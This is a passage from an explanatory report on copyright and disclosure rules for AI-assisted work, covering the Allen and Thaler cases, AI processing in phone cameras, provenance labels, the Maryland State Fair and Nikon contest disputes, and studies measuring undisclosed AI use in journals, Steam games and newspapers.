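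Unpredictability is a less reliable argument. Some systems let users fix a "seed", the number that starts the generation, and then return almost the same image every time for the same prompt. A user who does this can largely predict the picture after seeing it once, but has no more control over the cat's breed than before. The Office acknowledges that the degree of human control matters more than predictability.

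Some other countries that require human authorship draw the line elsewhere. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court considered the user's choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments an expression of his personality. Japanese guidelines list the number of attempts as a relevant factor. The American rule gives no credit for effort, but Allen's 624 prompts would have counted in his favour under either the Chinese or the Japanese approach.

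### When changes to an output count

A person who changes an AI output can claim copyright in the changes if they are creative enough, but the remaining AI-generated material stays unprotected.

Many image tools now combine prompting and editing. Midjourney lets users select part of a picture and generate it again with a new prompt. In its demonstration, a user replaces a meadow trail with a stream. The U.S. Copyright Office writes that these tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements. It decides case by case whether the result is original enough for copyright.

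This weakens the distinction between prompting and editing. Someone who replaces twenty areas of a picture one at a time types a prompt for each, and the machine draws it, but she decides where everything goes, much as Kashtanova arranged the panels of *Zarya*. She may be able to claim copyright in the arrangement, though not in the individual areas. Someone who produced an equally complex picture with one long prompt could claim no copyright in it, even if she had imagined it in the same detail.

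In the report, the Office is more lenient about AI that merely assists a person. Film companies and others mentioned tools that make actors look younger or remove crowds from a scene, and the Office agreed that uses that enhance human expression do not limit protection. But it looks more closely when the system makes expressive choices. A tool that removes a crowd has to invent whatever was behind it, so it could count as assistance when it fills a small gap but need further analysis when it fills half the frame.

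### Allen's camera analogy

Allen sued the Office in a Colorado federal court in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the court to decide the case in his favour, comparing his use of AI to photography (Law360, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, "Artist Seeking Copyright Of AI Image Equates Use To Cameras").

The analogy goes back to the 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph by Napoleon Sarony. The court rejected the argument, made by the company that had copied the photograph, that photographs have no human author because a camera is a machine. Allen infers that a person can be the author of an image without forming it by hand. He adds that photography has always involved luck, since a photographer can't make a bird fly into the frame.

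In its January 2026 reply, the U.S. Copyright Office agrees that using a machine does not rule out authorship and that randomness does not bar registration. It argues that Sarony won because he himself posed his subject, chose the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. Allen described prompts about the picture's subject, tone, colours, composition and era, but he did not claim to have specified the number of people, their dresses or where the light fell.

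Allen also cited a law review article according to which Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. If so, Sarony gave instructions, much as a prompter does. The government responds that the court never considered any assistants. That is a fair answer about the precedent, since courts follow what an earlier court decided on the facts it had, but it doesn't explain why instructions to an assistant should count more toward authorship than instructions to Midjourney. The 2025 report partly explains the difference by noting that a person who hires an artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's work, though the artist may still be the sole author.

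The government also points out that photographers do not own everything in their pictures. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), an appeals court considered a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders in front of a church. The photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the church or the blue sky.

That case also helps Allen a little. Photographers do not normally have to disclaim churches and skies when they register a picture, so he could reasonably ask why he should have to disclaim his opera singers. One difference is that viewers know a photographer did not build the church, but they cannot tell by looking at *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* which parts came from Midjourney. Without a disclaimer, the public record would mislead people about what they may copy.

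Allen's analogy has some merit, because a careless holiday snapshot can earn copyright with far less thought than he put into his picture. But the photographer chose where to stand and when to press the button, which directly fixed the angle and the moment. Allen's choices affected the picture only through a system that might not follow them. Midjourney warned users in its instructions at the time that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that anything they left out would be random.

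He also damaged his case by refusing to reveal his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. If the final prompt had described every figure and light source, it would have been his best evidence. Without the prompt, the court has only his general description and the finished picture.

The government's argument is a weaker guide to current tools because its evidence concerns Midjourney as it worked in 2022, when Allen could accept or reject a whole image but could not ask for one sleeve to be red. A footnote in the brief sets aside newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. The 2025 report also allows that better control could lead to a different conclusion, but warns that more automation could have the opposite effect. Some systems already rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything, which adds another step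 where the machine makes choices.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and the courts

The courts have ruled clearly only on works with no human contribution. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In his application, he described it as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine" and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author.

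The Review Board refused registration in February 2022. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", and the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

When the Supreme Court declines a case, it leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling in Thaler's case does not settle how much a person must contribute. Thaler had said that he played no role in generating the image, so the court did not have to decide whether a hundred prompts, a sketch or a day of retouching would have been enough.

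The appeals court also based its ruling on the Copyright Act, so Congress could try to amend the Act to protect machine-made works, though it is still unclear whether the Constitution, which refers to "authors", would allow this. The Office sees no need for a change. About half of the more than 10,000 comments it received on AI dealt with protection for AI outputs, and most of those commenters considered existing law adequate. Some people argued that protection would encourage more creative work, while others feared that a mass of AI output would leave humans with less reason to create.

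Allen's case could bring the first ruling on prompts. Law360 reported in April 2025 that Allen had hired the lawyer who also represents Thaler. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting Allen that September. The government filed its reply and its own request for judgment on 16 January 2026. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

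The ruling may not settle whether Allen is the picture's author. Courts interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, but they overturn the Office's application of it only if the decision was arbitrary or lacked adequate support in the evidence. A judge could therefore uphold the refusal without agreeing that Allen was not the author, for example because the Office had reasonable grounds to demand a disclaimer. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only order the Office to reconsider the application, not to register the picture.

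### Registering the flood essay

The flood writer can register her essay without giving up any of her AI tools. But she has to separate her own contribution from their output, which is easier for some parts than others.

| Part of the work | What she can claim | What she should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Text with AI spelling corrections | All of it | Nothing |
| Paragraph the chatbot rewrote | Her own expression that is still recognisable | The chatbot's wording |
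| AI translation | Her original text, and perhaps its expression as it survives in translation | The system's wording |
| Painted-over cover | Her brushwork, if creative enough | The generated picture |
| Photograph without the passer-by | The photograph | Perhaps nothing, if the filled gap is small |

The paragraph is a borderline case. It makes up only about a thirtieth of the text, but it is much longer than the brief quotes and short phrases to which the Office compares de minimis material. If the chatbot changed only a few words, she could reasonably ignore the changes. If it rebuilt every sentence, she should exclude its wording from her copyright claim. She could also restore her own paragraph and disclose nothing, because the Office is not concerned with discarded drafts.

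She can avoid most of the difficulty with the translation by registering the original. If she registers the translation as well, she can argue that her account of the flood, with its scenes and their order, remains visible in it, as Kashtanova's drawing does in *Rose Enigma*. The 2025 report mentions translation as one way a person might use AI on their own work, but does not explain how much expression survives when a machine has replaced every word. Nobody has a copyright in the machine's new wording, although a human translator would have had a separate one in theirs.

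The cover most resembles Allen's picture. Painting a few highlights onto the water would give her copyright in almost nothing important. If she painted new houses, people and weather over most of the surface, she would hold copyright in all of those additions, though perhaps not in the composition underneath. She probably could not separately claim the arrangement of one cover, one photograph and the essay, because the Office generally considers two or three elements too few.

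She could describe her contribution on the form as "text, photograph and painting added to AI-generated artwork", and the excluded material as "AI-generated artwork and some AI-generated text". She does not have to name the chatbot or count the sentences it wrote. If a newspaper later copied the essay without permission, she could sue over her text and photograph, but she would have no copyright claim if it used only the generated town from beneath her paint.

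## Tools with built-in AI: what happens when ordinary editing triggers a rule

Most of these rules depend on people knowing whether they used AI. The US Copyright Office relies on what applicants report, journals ask for a declaration, and the children's book society SCBWI has a box to tick. The flood writer can easily report using a chatbot in a browser, but she may have no idea whether her phone used AI on a photo. The phone can run several AI features between the press of the shutter and the finished picture.

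### A phone photograph from sensor to file

A ban on everything the camera did not measure would exclude nearly every colour photograph. A camera sensor is a grid of tiny light detectors. In most phones, each detector sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring detectors, so about two thirds of the colour values in the picture are calculated. Digital cameras worked this way long before generative AI.

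The next step is **multi-frame merging**, in which the phone takes a rapid burst of pictures, lines them up and averages them. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging nine frames cuts it to a third. Combining darker and brighter frames also keeps detail in both a shadowed doorway and a bright sky. All of this detail comes through the lens, but the merged picture may not match any single instant. If a branch floats past during the burst, the software selects which frame to show.

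**Noise removal** cleans up the remaining speckle. A simple filter blends neighbouring pixels and loses some fine texture. A neural network trained on noisy and clean pictures predicts what the clean version would look like. In well-lit parts of a photograph, it mostly recovers what the sensor recorded. In a very dark corner, the recording may not show whether a wall is brick or plaster, and the network may invent detail based on textures that were common in its training pictures.

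**Upscaling** enlarges the picture by adding pixels. If the width and height double, three of every four pixels are new. Older software fills them in by blending the pixels around them, which adds no detail. An AI upscaler can add sharp edges and texture, so a distant shop sign may become readable but have the wrong letters. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, runs a generative model at its longest zoom settings, so its owner can use generative AI just by taking a picture.

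Viewers may not be able to tell a heavily upscaled photo from a fabricated one. PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026) quotes a critic who attacked the winning photo in lens maker Tokina's contest without knowing whether it was "a completely false photo or heavily upscaled". Tokina replaced the winner.

**Object removal** requires software to fill in whatever the object was hiding, such as the wall behind a passer-by. Older tools cover the gap with pixels from elsewhere in the photograph, while newer ones may use a model to generate the fill. A ban on generative AI applies only to the second method, although neither shows what the wall looked like.

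**Generative fill**, which hid an irrelevant passer-by, can also add things that were never there. If the writer selected the same gap and asked for a pile of sandbags or a rescue boat, the result would be false evidence about the emergency response.

### Writing tools and game engines

Writing software has changed in a similar way. Grammarly began in 2009 as a grammar checker and in 2023 added a generative assistant that drafts and rewrites text. A user can now correct "rised" to "rose", rephrase the sentence and ask for a more persuasive paragraph in the same program. A journal's copy-editing exemption may cover the correction but not the new paragraph, so an editor can't judge from "I used Grammarly" alone whether the exemption applies.

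Code editors that once completed variable names now write whole functions. Unity, a widely used program for making games, has built generators for textures, animation and sound into its editor. Steam exempts code helpers from its reporting rule but not artwork that players see, so a developer may have to report one AI feature and not another in the same program. Some graphics cards use AI to insert extra frames while a game is running, so players can see generated pictures in a game whose developers never used AI.

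### What provenance metadata leaves out

Provenance metadata, such as the signed metadata called for in the EU's code of practice, can also record a file's editing history. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. Software that follows it can list actions such as cropping, changing colours or adding material, and can attach a code showing whether a picture is a camera recording, wholly AI-generated or a mixture. A digital signature makes later tampering with the record detectable.

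The record is better at showing that an AI edit took place than how much it mattered. Suppose the flood photograph has 12 million pixels. The writer uses a generative tool to remove a speck of dust covering 400 pixels, about 0.003% of the picture. Someone else uses the same tool to remove a police officer covering 60,000 pixels, or 0.5%. Both files could contain the same action and the same code for a mixture of camera and AI material.

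The standard also allows software to record which area changed, but doesn't require it. A record of the area would show that the officer was larger than the speck, but wouldn't distinguish the officer from a litter bin of the same size.

Whether an AI edit is recorded also depends on the software. One program may record a trivial AI edit in the picture's metadata, while another that doesn't support the standard may leave no record of any AI edit. A platform that relies on this metadata will then label the first picture and miss the second.

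### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In April 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would put a "Made with AI" label on pictures, video and audio when it detected standard industry signals of AI use or the uploader disclosed it. The labels began to appear in May, and photographers soon found them on pictures they had taken with cameras. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found one on his own work and told TechCrunch that he suspected a change in Adobe's cropping tool had caused it.

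The metadata could be accurate even when Meta's label was misleading. If a photographer removed a speck with a generative tool, the file correctly recorded some AI use, but Meta then labelled the whole photograph because of that record.

On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", acknowledging that minor retouching had triggered the old one. With the new wording, Meta no longer claimed that AI had made the picture, but it also told viewers less. In September Meta moved the notice into the post's menu for content it detected as only edited with AI, and kept the visible label for content it detected as generated by an AI tool.

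Meta sorts pictures by whether AI generated or edited them, and it has moved the notice for edited pictures to a menu. A photographer who uses AI to remove dust therefore no longer has a prominent AI label over her work. But viewers also have to open the menu to learn that AI removed a police officer from a news photograph, an edit that could reverse its meaning.

### The ram at the Maryland State Fair

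Editing rules written for older software can allow far more than organisers expect. In August 2026, Guy Alston's AI-altered photo *The R.A.M.* won first place in the "Neon Lights" class at the Maryland State Fair. Bensimon (2026) reported in *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* that the backlash prompted new rules on generative AI.

Maryland State Fair's *Section H* (2026) advises most entrants that "Less is more". It mentions removing red-eye, cropping and adjusting the angle, and tells entrants to use the sharpen button only once. In classes that allow Photoshop embellishment, entrants may "go hog wild". Pictures in the Neon Lights class "may be embellished", and the rules do not mention AI.

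The Baltimore photographer Michael Wriston (2026), in *An open letter to the Board of Directors*, argued that the winning picture broke the contest's rules because it did not appear to come from a camera. He thought someone had generated it from a text prompt. Bensimon describes it instead as an AI-altered photograph. If Alston altered a photograph, he has a good defence, because the organisers set no upper limit on embellishment in the class. That defence fails if the picture began as a prompt, because such a picture doesn't belong in a photography contest.

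Wriston asked the fair to withdraw the prize, ban AI-generated images and make entrants declare that they had captured their work with a camera. That declaration would exclude pictures made only from prompts, but not necessarily a heavily altered photograph, since the entrant could truthfully say it started in a camera.

First prize was $11, which Wriston found especially disturbing because there was so little to gain by cheating. But the small prize also makes it more plausible that an entrant invited to go hog wild thought AI was allowed. The organisers said they would change the rules for the next contest, according to gen-ai.news' *Photographers Outraged After Heavily AI-Edited Image Wins State Fair Photo Competition* (2026).

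### Nikon's disqualified microscope video

Nikon had a rule on AI but reached two opposite decisions about the same video. Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University, won first prize in its 2026 Small World in Motion contest for films made through microscopes. On 16 September, *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs* (Finlay and Reck, 2026) presented the winning video as a view of cells in a child with a rare genetic disorder. The caption identified the disorder as primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD), which affects the cilia, the tiny moving hairs that line the airways.

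Robert Hirst of Leicester University, who has diagnosed PCD for 20 years, wrote on LinkedIn that the cilia looked nothing like those of patients. Other researchers questioned the scale and the biology. Khedkar (2026) reports in *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* that Nikon at first held that Xu had used AI to enhance real microscope data, which it distinguished from "image generation from scratch". On that reading, the video complied with the rules.

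According to gen-ai.news' *Nikon microscopic video competition winner disqualified for using generative AI* (2026), Xu had described his technique as "an unsupervised neural-network method" that helped distinguish and display structures. "Unsupervised" means the network learned without human-labelled examples. The term does not indicate whether the network only separated structures in the recording or also drew new ones.

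As the criticism continued, TechRadar's *Nikon says it's 'carefully re-reviewing' prize-winning microscope video amid AI allegations* reported on 1 October that the company was investigating. Nikon also changed the caption to call the video a rendition. A week later, Pleasantine Mill's *Please sign and share* (2026) asked microscopists to sign an open letter to Nikon. According to Mill, Xu had said that the areas beneath the cilia were "rendered" from a greyscale recording. The letter's organisers wanted Nikon to release that recording and the full methods, because outsiders could not otherwise check what the microscope had recorded.

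They planned to send the letter on 13 October, but Nikon announced its decision on 9 October. Nikon said the video "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI". It moved Nguyen Nam Nhat's film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism into first place. Nikon added that the decision was not a judgment of Xu's intent or scientific contributions, and that it needed to revisit its rules and evaluation procedures.

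The rule was very short. Mill reports that it barred AI-generated videos and let Nikon request the original. Nikon's rules for the sister contest in still photography similarly bar "AI generated images" without defining them. Nikon did not publish the details of its review, so it is unclear whether it learned something new about the video or changed its interpretation of "generated", which future entrants would need to know.

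Nikon's first reading was too lenient for a scientific contest. If only generation from scratch counts as AI-generated, entrants can invent most of a cell as long as they start with some real footage. But a strict ban on AI would be too broad. Mill notes that microscopists already use it to remove noise, mark the boundaries of structures, separate overlapping signals and reconstruct images. Mill's group does not oppose these uses, but wants a discussion of where enhancement ends and generation begins.

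The Nikon Photo Contest, a separate competition for general photography and film, bans AI-generated entries but lets entrants edit their own pictures with AI. Xu's video might have been eligible under a similar rule. An invented texture may be a matter of taste in general photography, but viewers of a film about a disease may take it as evidence of what diseased cells look like.

### Permitted tools, permitted effects or changed meaning

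Contest organisers can respond to built-in AI by listing permitted tools, listing permitted effects, or asking whether an edit changed the picture's meaning. The 2026 rules in San Diego County Fair's *Photography* combine all three. They prohibit generative AI, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but allow corrections such as cropping, noise reduction, cloning and stitching pictures into a panorama. Entrants may use Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill, which fills a selected gap, if it does not significantly alter "the primary photographic content". They must also name their software and any special techniques on the entry form.

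**Lists of tools** are easy to follow at first, but they go out of date fastest. In 2024 Adobe gave Photoshop's Remove tool a generative mode, with an automatic setting that lets the software decide when to use it. A contest that had approved the tool by name would then have approved generative AI as well. San Diego's rules allow "removing" but ban generative AI, so an entrant who leaves the tool on automatic might break the ban while using a permitted technique. Organisers could specify version numbers, but many programs update themselves and few entrants know which version they used for a given image.

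**Lists of effects** last longer because they don't depend on product names. LCE Group's *AI Policy v1* (2026), for a British photography competition, excludes alterations that introduce "synthetic content not captured by a camera". It generally permits colour correction, cropping and the removal of dust or blemishes. Strictly, removing a blemish also introduces something the camera did not capture, so the list of permitted edits works as an exception to the definition. That list can stay the same whether the photographer uses a brush or a neural network.

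But an effect can keep its name while the software does much more. Noise reduction used to smooth away speckle and can now fill in missing brickwork. Maryland's limit of one press of the sharpen button made sense when each press made a small, fixed change, but one press of an AI sharpener might redraw a face. Organisers can keep rules from going out of date as quickly by limiting the result as well as naming the effect, for example by allowing noise reduction only if it adds no structure absent from the original file.

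**Tests of meaning**, which ask whether an edit changes what a picture conveys, go out of date most slowly because they apply to any software. The EU uses one for some edits. Decisions on borderline cases may still change as generated detail becomes common in phone pictures and audiences come to expect it. These tests also don't cover much of what photography judges reward. AI might add crisp feathers to a blurred kingfisher without changing what the picture shows, and the photographer could then win because of detail her lens never captured.

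The remedies would treat four edits differently.

| Edit | Ban on named generative tools | List of permitted effects | Test of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust speck removed with a banned generative tool | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Feathers invented by an unlisted noise-reduction tool | Allowed | Allowed, unless the list limits the result | Probably allowed |
| Heavily embellished ram | Depends on the tool | Allowed if the class permits embellishment | Probably allowed, if viewers expect fantasy |
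| Microscope video with invented cells | Depends on the tool | Excluded if the list bars new structures | Excluded |

A contest about photographic skill therefore does best with a list of effects that it revises every year. For news and science, it matters more whether an edit changes what the image means. Scientific images also need a limit on invented structure, because a detail that seems trivial to one viewer may be the evidence another needs.

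Judges may need the original file to apply either kind of rule, and both San Diego and Nikon reserve the right to ask for it. But a phone photographer's earliest file is often the one the phone saved after merging frames and removing noise. Unless she set the phone to keep less processed data, she may have nothing that shows what its built-in AI added.

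## Audits of disclosure: how much AI use goes unreported

Researchers estimate how much AI use goes unreported by comparing two totals. They count the papers that disclose AI use, and they use the wording of all the papers together to estimate how many authors used AI. They work with totals because journals publish millions of papers each year, and nobody can check each one the way a contest can ask a photographer for her original file.

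### Estimating AI use from word counts

Chatbots favour certain words, from rare ones like "delves" to common ones like "these" and "potential". People use these words too, so they can't prove that a particular paper involved an LLM. But when a word suddenly becomes more common across hundreds of thousands of papers, the size of the increase gives a rough measure of how many were processed with an LLM. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) introduced this excess-word method and estimated that at least 11% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were processed this way.

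Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied the method to 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They extended each marker word's 2018–2022 trend to predict how often it would appear without LLMs. The trend predicted that "these" would appear in 33 of every 100 abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50.

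An LLM can add "these" only to abstracts it processes, so it must have processed at least 17 of the 100. The true number is higher, because some of the processed abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Suppose an LLM processed 25 abstracts and put "these" in every one. The other 75 would contain it at the old rate of 33%, which adds about 25 and brings the total to 50. The lowest share that fits the counts is 25%, or (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33). If LLMs put "these" in only two thirds of the abstracts they process, the share would have to be about 50%. The counts don't show how often processed abstracts contain the word, so one word gives only a lower bound on the share.

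Holzwarth and colleagues got closer to the actual share by counting papers that contain at least one word from a large set. If the set is large enough, nearly every text that an LLM has processed contains at least one. They estimate that authors used LLMs for 53% of abstracts and 77% of full papers in 2025, rising to 68% and 89% in December. A full paper counts if an LLM helped with any part of it. In passages of equal length, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

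In a simulation, this approach recovered the correct share to within two percentage points. But the simulated human authors never changed their vocabulary, whereas real ones may pick up words from the AI text they read. In one calculation, 83% of full papers contained a marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, which implies that about 70% involved an LLM if human habits stayed the same. If the share among papers written without an LLM had risen to 88%, the estimate would be 58%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore calls its figure a "conditional lower bound", which holds only if authors did not change their style for other reasons, such as imitating what they read or following new instructions from journals.

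In the mixture method, researchers take papers from before ChatGPT, have an LLM rewrite them, and count how often each word appears in both versions. They then find the blend of human and AI text that best matches newer papers. For example, if "crucial" appears in 4% of human sentences, 12% of rewritten ones and 6% of sentences in new papers, a blend of three quarters human text and one quarter AI text would fit. The real calculation fits many words at once. Liang et al. (2025) used this method to estimate LLM-modified content at up to 22% in computer science papers, and up to 9% in mathematics papers and the *Nature* group of journals.

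These results depend on which model and prompt produced the AI sample. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one estimating 18% and the other 35%. The human sample also matters, because a phrase that is unusual in one country or field may be normal in another. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests this by comparing estimates based on one pooled sample with those based on a separate sample for each country and field. It also runs the method on papers from 2021, where any AI text it detects must be an error.

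Researchers can also run a detector on each paper and count how many it flags. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (Nanyang Technological University, 2026) describes an analysis by Richard She in which the detector Pangram classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 77% for the same year, about six times as much. Both figures could be roughly right if most authors let AI edit their sentences and relatively few let it write whole passages.

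### One disclosure in a thousand

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, about one in a thousand, that disclosed using AI for writing. The share rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in January to March 2025. The paper estimates that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

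That ratio corresponds to about 17% of papers involving AI, which He and Bu estimated with the mixture method. If the true share were closer to the 77% that Holzwarth and colleagues found in biomedicine, there would be about 180 papers involving AI for every disclosure. The gap is very large either way, but its size depends mostly on the estimate of AI use.

He and Bu report disclosures from the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would miss anything an author told the editor only in a cover letter or submission form. Their sample also leans towards open-access journals, whose papers were easier to download.

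Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, found a similar gap in larger databases. Of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the Web of Science index, 1,551 (about 0.06%) had a visible disclosure. Gray estimates that LLMs were used in at least 10% of that year's papers. The highest estimate, 12%, is based on comparing the growth in papers containing at least two of eight marker words with the fastest growth in any year from 2017 to 2022. As a check, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which chatbots would not be expected to overuse, and found almost no excess.

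Studies of single fields have found higher disclosure rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%). *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in one ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026.

### Journals with and without a policy

He and Bu also classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy they could find. They then estimated AI use in 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. Estimated use grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.72).

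He and Bu's result is weaker evidence against the policies than their paper's title suggests. Nearly all the policies allow AI, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce its use. They grouped the 27 bans with the disclosure rules because there were too few bans to analyse separately, so the result doesn't show whether a ban works. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been only weeks old.

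Journal policies seem to have made little difference to whether authors disclose AI use. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed it appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one (about 70%). A proper comparison would need the total number of papers in journals with and without a policy.

A ban on AI in peer review had at most a brief effect at the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on peer-review reports submitted to the AACR's ten journals (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Detections fell in late 2023, after the ban began, and then started rising again.

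### What authors report when a journal asks directly

Authors disclose AI use much more often when they have to answer a question about it. BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, made such a question compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%) reported AI use by November, 87% of them to improve the writing. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted 2,257 declarations among 82,829 submissions (2.7%) to 13 JAMA Network journals in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

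Much of what authors tell editors may never reach readers. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, one of the 13 journals. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues read the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that the same journal published between January 2022 and March 2025, and found that only 15 (0.2%) mentioned an LLM's help with the writing (*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, 2026). The comparison is rough because some of the articles predate the journal's disclosure rule, and the declarations on the submission form include other uses, such as data analysis.

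Wolfrath and colleagues also ran a detector on the same articles. It flagged 195, only six of which disclosed AI use. It did not flag the other nine articles with disclosures, perhaps because AI had changed too little of their text. The researchers searched for disclosures using the names of particular models, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI writing tool".

A detector of LLM-generated text flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the AACR in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) cites a *Nature* report that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it.

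Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often than doctors do. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR asked even about help with grammar, and 96.5% of the statements in its submissions mentioned editing. Computer scientists may also feel less embarrassed about using AI.

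Disclosures can be uninformative even when the disclosure rate is high. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, an LLM only polished the language. That may be true of all 95 papers, but the authors evidently didn't write the statement to describe their own work.

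### Disclosures on Steam and in newspapers

Steam's disclosures are easier to count because they appear in the same place on every store page. Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) reported that nearly 8,000 titles disclosed generative AI use, up from about 1,000 a year earlier. That was 7% of Steam's library, and the share was about 20% among games released so far that year. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by fragwyz, checked all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 and found a disclosure on roughly one in three new games by the end of that period. TechWorld BD's *Nearly One in Five Steam Next Fest Demos* (2026) reported disclosures for 1,704 of about 8,700 demos at the June 2026 event.

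*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) calls counts of games that disclose AI use "floors, not ceilings", because developers report their own AI use and Valve enforces the rule loosely. Without an independent estimate of AI use in the same games, these counts can't show how much goes unreported. They also treat partial disclosures as complete. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) describes developers who reported AI audio while players could see signs of AI in the artwork.

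Some AI use appears to be reported late. Among AI games with significant revenue, fragwyz found that 22% had added the notice after release, many of them around the time Valve revised its form in January 2026. Some developers may have added AI content in an update, but the timing suggests that others were correcting an omission. The revision may have prompted them by drawing attention to the rule or clarifying it.

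Contests are harder to audit with word counts because the method needs thousands of texts, and the Nebula Awards' final ballot normally has six works in each category. Newspapers publish enough for a large audit, although *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a detector, Pangram, instead of word counts. Pangram flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any AI use. Even under EU law, a missing label would not prove a breach, because an editor might have reviewed the article.

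### Concealment, exempt use and estimation error

The gap between estimated and reported AI use may exist because authors are hiding their use, because they believe it is too minor to report, or because the estimates are too high. Each audit rules out a different explanation.

| Audit | Declared AI use | Estimated or detected AI use | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu, papers since 2023 | 0.1% | About 17% in early 2025 | Visible disclosures are common |
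| Wolfrath and colleagues, published articles | 0.2% | 2.7%, and 11.3% in the last month | False positives explain the recent rise |
| Evanko and Di Natale, abstracts from 2024 | Not compared | 23% | False positives explain most detections |
| AlFayyad and colleagues, submissions to BMJ Group | 5.7% | Not estimated | Authors simply missed the request |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi, ICLR submissions | 64% | Not estimated | Authors generally refuse to disclose |
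| fragwyz, new Steam games in mid-2026 | About 33% | Not estimated | Few new games use AI |

Estimation error can't explain most of the gap. The AACR's detector wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts in manuscripts from before ChatGPT. At that rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024 would be mistakes. Human writing has probably changed since then, but hardly enough to raise the error rate a hundredfold. Error matters more for small differences, such as those between countries or consecutive years.

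Gray found some evidence that authors were concealing AI use. In spring 2024, researchers publicised several words as signs of AI writing. Those words soon levelled off or became rarer in new papers, while less well-known markers kept spreading. Some authors may have been hiding their use of AI, but others may have decided that "delve" was bad style, and newer chatbots may also have used it less.

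Gray also points out that authors seem more willing to admit to editing with AI than to drafting with it. In a 2025 survey, 28% of researchers said they had edited papers with AI and 8% said they had used it to write a draft, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The ratio was more than 20 to 1 in published disclosures but only about 6 to 1 on the JAMA Network's submission forms, so some authors who don't disclose drafting in print may admit it to an editor. He and Bu suggest that authors fear for their reputations, and Times Higher Education put that explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

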